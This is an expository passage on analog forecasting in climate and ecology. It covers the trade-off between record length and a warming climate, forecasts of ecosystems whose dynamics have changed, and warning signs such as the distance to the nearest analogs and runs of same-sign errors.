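### How much old data to keep

Dropping old cases leaves a forecaster with fewer analogs, but keeping them averages in outcomes from a different climate. The table shows this trade-off for a climate that warms by 0.03°C a year, assuming one good analog every four years on average and a standard deviation of 3°C in the outcomes. The combined error is the typical error in the estimated average outcome, and excludes the randomness of the outcome being forecast.

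| Years kept | Analogs | Error from averaging few outcomes | Error from warming | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1.34°C | 0.30°C | 1.37°C |
| 40 | 10 | 0.95°C | 0.60°C | 1.12°C |
| 80 | 20 | 0.67°C | 1.20°C | 1.37°C |

The best length of record to keep here is 40 years, but removing the warming from the outcomes would work better because all 80 years would then be usable. The error would fall to about 0.67°C if the trend were known exactly.

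Rare events are a further reason to use a long library, because forecasts underestimate strong winds more when the archive is short. In the mallard study, cutting the library to 15 years also increased the error. But Yiou and Déandréis, who use pressure maps going back to 1948, note that data from before the satellite era are less consistent and can contain artificial breaks. They expected this to have little effect on their forecasts, because most of the breaks are in the Southern Hemisphere and the Arctic, and because they were not studying trends.

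### Changed ecosystems

An ecosystem's dynamics can change abruptly, for example when a new predator arrives. Suppose fish counts of 5,000 this year and 2,000 last year used to be followed by a count of about 8,000. Once the predator is established, the same two counts may be followed by 5,000. The past states still match the present one, but their outcomes are no longer a reliable basis for a forecast.

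Many ecologists think that equations based on causes should transfer better to new conditions. In *Better Model Transfers Require Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Bouchet, Peterson and colleagues agree that prediction under new conditions requires understanding the mechanisms. They object that models built on mechanisms need detailed data, so ecologists have successfully built them only for the most charismatic, well-studied or economically valuable species. Small changes in the parameters can also cause large errors. Rigorous tests of such models in unprecedented conditions are rare, so they consider it unproven that these models transfer better than correlational ones. For now, they recommend correlational models that take account of well-established mechanisms. They discuss ecological models in general and do not directly compare analog forecasting with equations.

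Even the correct equation forecasts poorly if nobody knows how fast the environment is changing. In *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) simulated a chaotic population whose environment could support a steadily changing number of animals. They forecast it with the same equation but an uncertain rate of environmental change. The more uncertain the rate, the sooner the forecasts failed, and within 30 generations they had almost no correlation with the simulated population.

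In another simulation, competing species evolved, but the forecasting model did not account for their evolution. Forecasts of the total mass of all species stayed useful for longer than forecasts of a single species, possibly because some species increased as others declined. A forecaster who expects an ecosystem to change may therefore do better by predicting total mass.

### Warning signs a forecaster can compute

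The spread of the outcomes is a poor warning that the present has no precedent. Suppose the river is at 8.0 meters and its three closest analogs were days at 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 meters. If their outcomes were 7.08, 7.20 and 7.32 meters, the standard deviation would be only 0.12 meters. If the river then reached 9.6 meters, the forecast would miss by 20 times the spread. The analogs agree because they resemble one another, although none of them resembles the present. The correction for strong winds adds the same amount to every outcome, so it leaves the spread unchanged even though extrapolating makes the forecast less certain.

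The distance to the analogs can show that the present has no close precedent. For example, a forecaster can compute the distance from every past state in the library to its tenth-closest analog and check where today's distance ranks. If today's distance is larger than 99 percent of the past ones, today's state is unusual compared with the rest of the library.

Platzer and colleagues' theory of these distances shows how far away an analog must be to cause concern. In a library of 10,000 independent states with ten dimensions, the tenth-closest analog lies at an average distance of 0.50, on a scale where a radius of 1 contains essentially all states. A distance of 0.55, only a tenth larger, would occur by chance in about one search in 5,000. However, the number of dimensions varies across the attractor, so a large distance can also mean that the system is in a part where close matches are always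 rare.

A forecaster can also keep only the analogs within a fixed distance of the present state, however many there are. If none qualifies, the library contains no close match. *Analogue Forecast System for Daily Precipitation Prediction Using Autoencoder Feature Extraction* suggests using such a threshold for Hong Kong's rainfall, or using fewer than 25 analogs in dry seasons, when good matches for wet days are scarcer. Choosing the right threshold would need further study.

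Several results support treating a large distance between the present state and its closest past matches as a warning sign. Van den Dool's small-area analogs beat persistence only when the match was close, and the wind studies found that the low bias depends on the gap between the present forecast and the matched ones. Distance is less informative at long lead times, when the error no longer depends on how good the match was, as in the wind-tunnel experiment.

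Analog forecasts can score well on past cases overall and still do poorly in the states where a warning is most needed. In the Missouri experiment, analogs greatly reduced the average absolute error but not the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. Rozoff and Alessandrini attribute this to a minority of cases that the analogs represented badly.

The distance to the closest past states can't reveal that the rules have changed if the present state still looks familiar, as with the new predator. Recent forecast errors are more useful then. If the method still works, each forecast is about equally likely to be too high or too low, so eight independent errors in a row would have the same sign only about once in 128 times. With yearly counts, a run that long takes eight years to observe.
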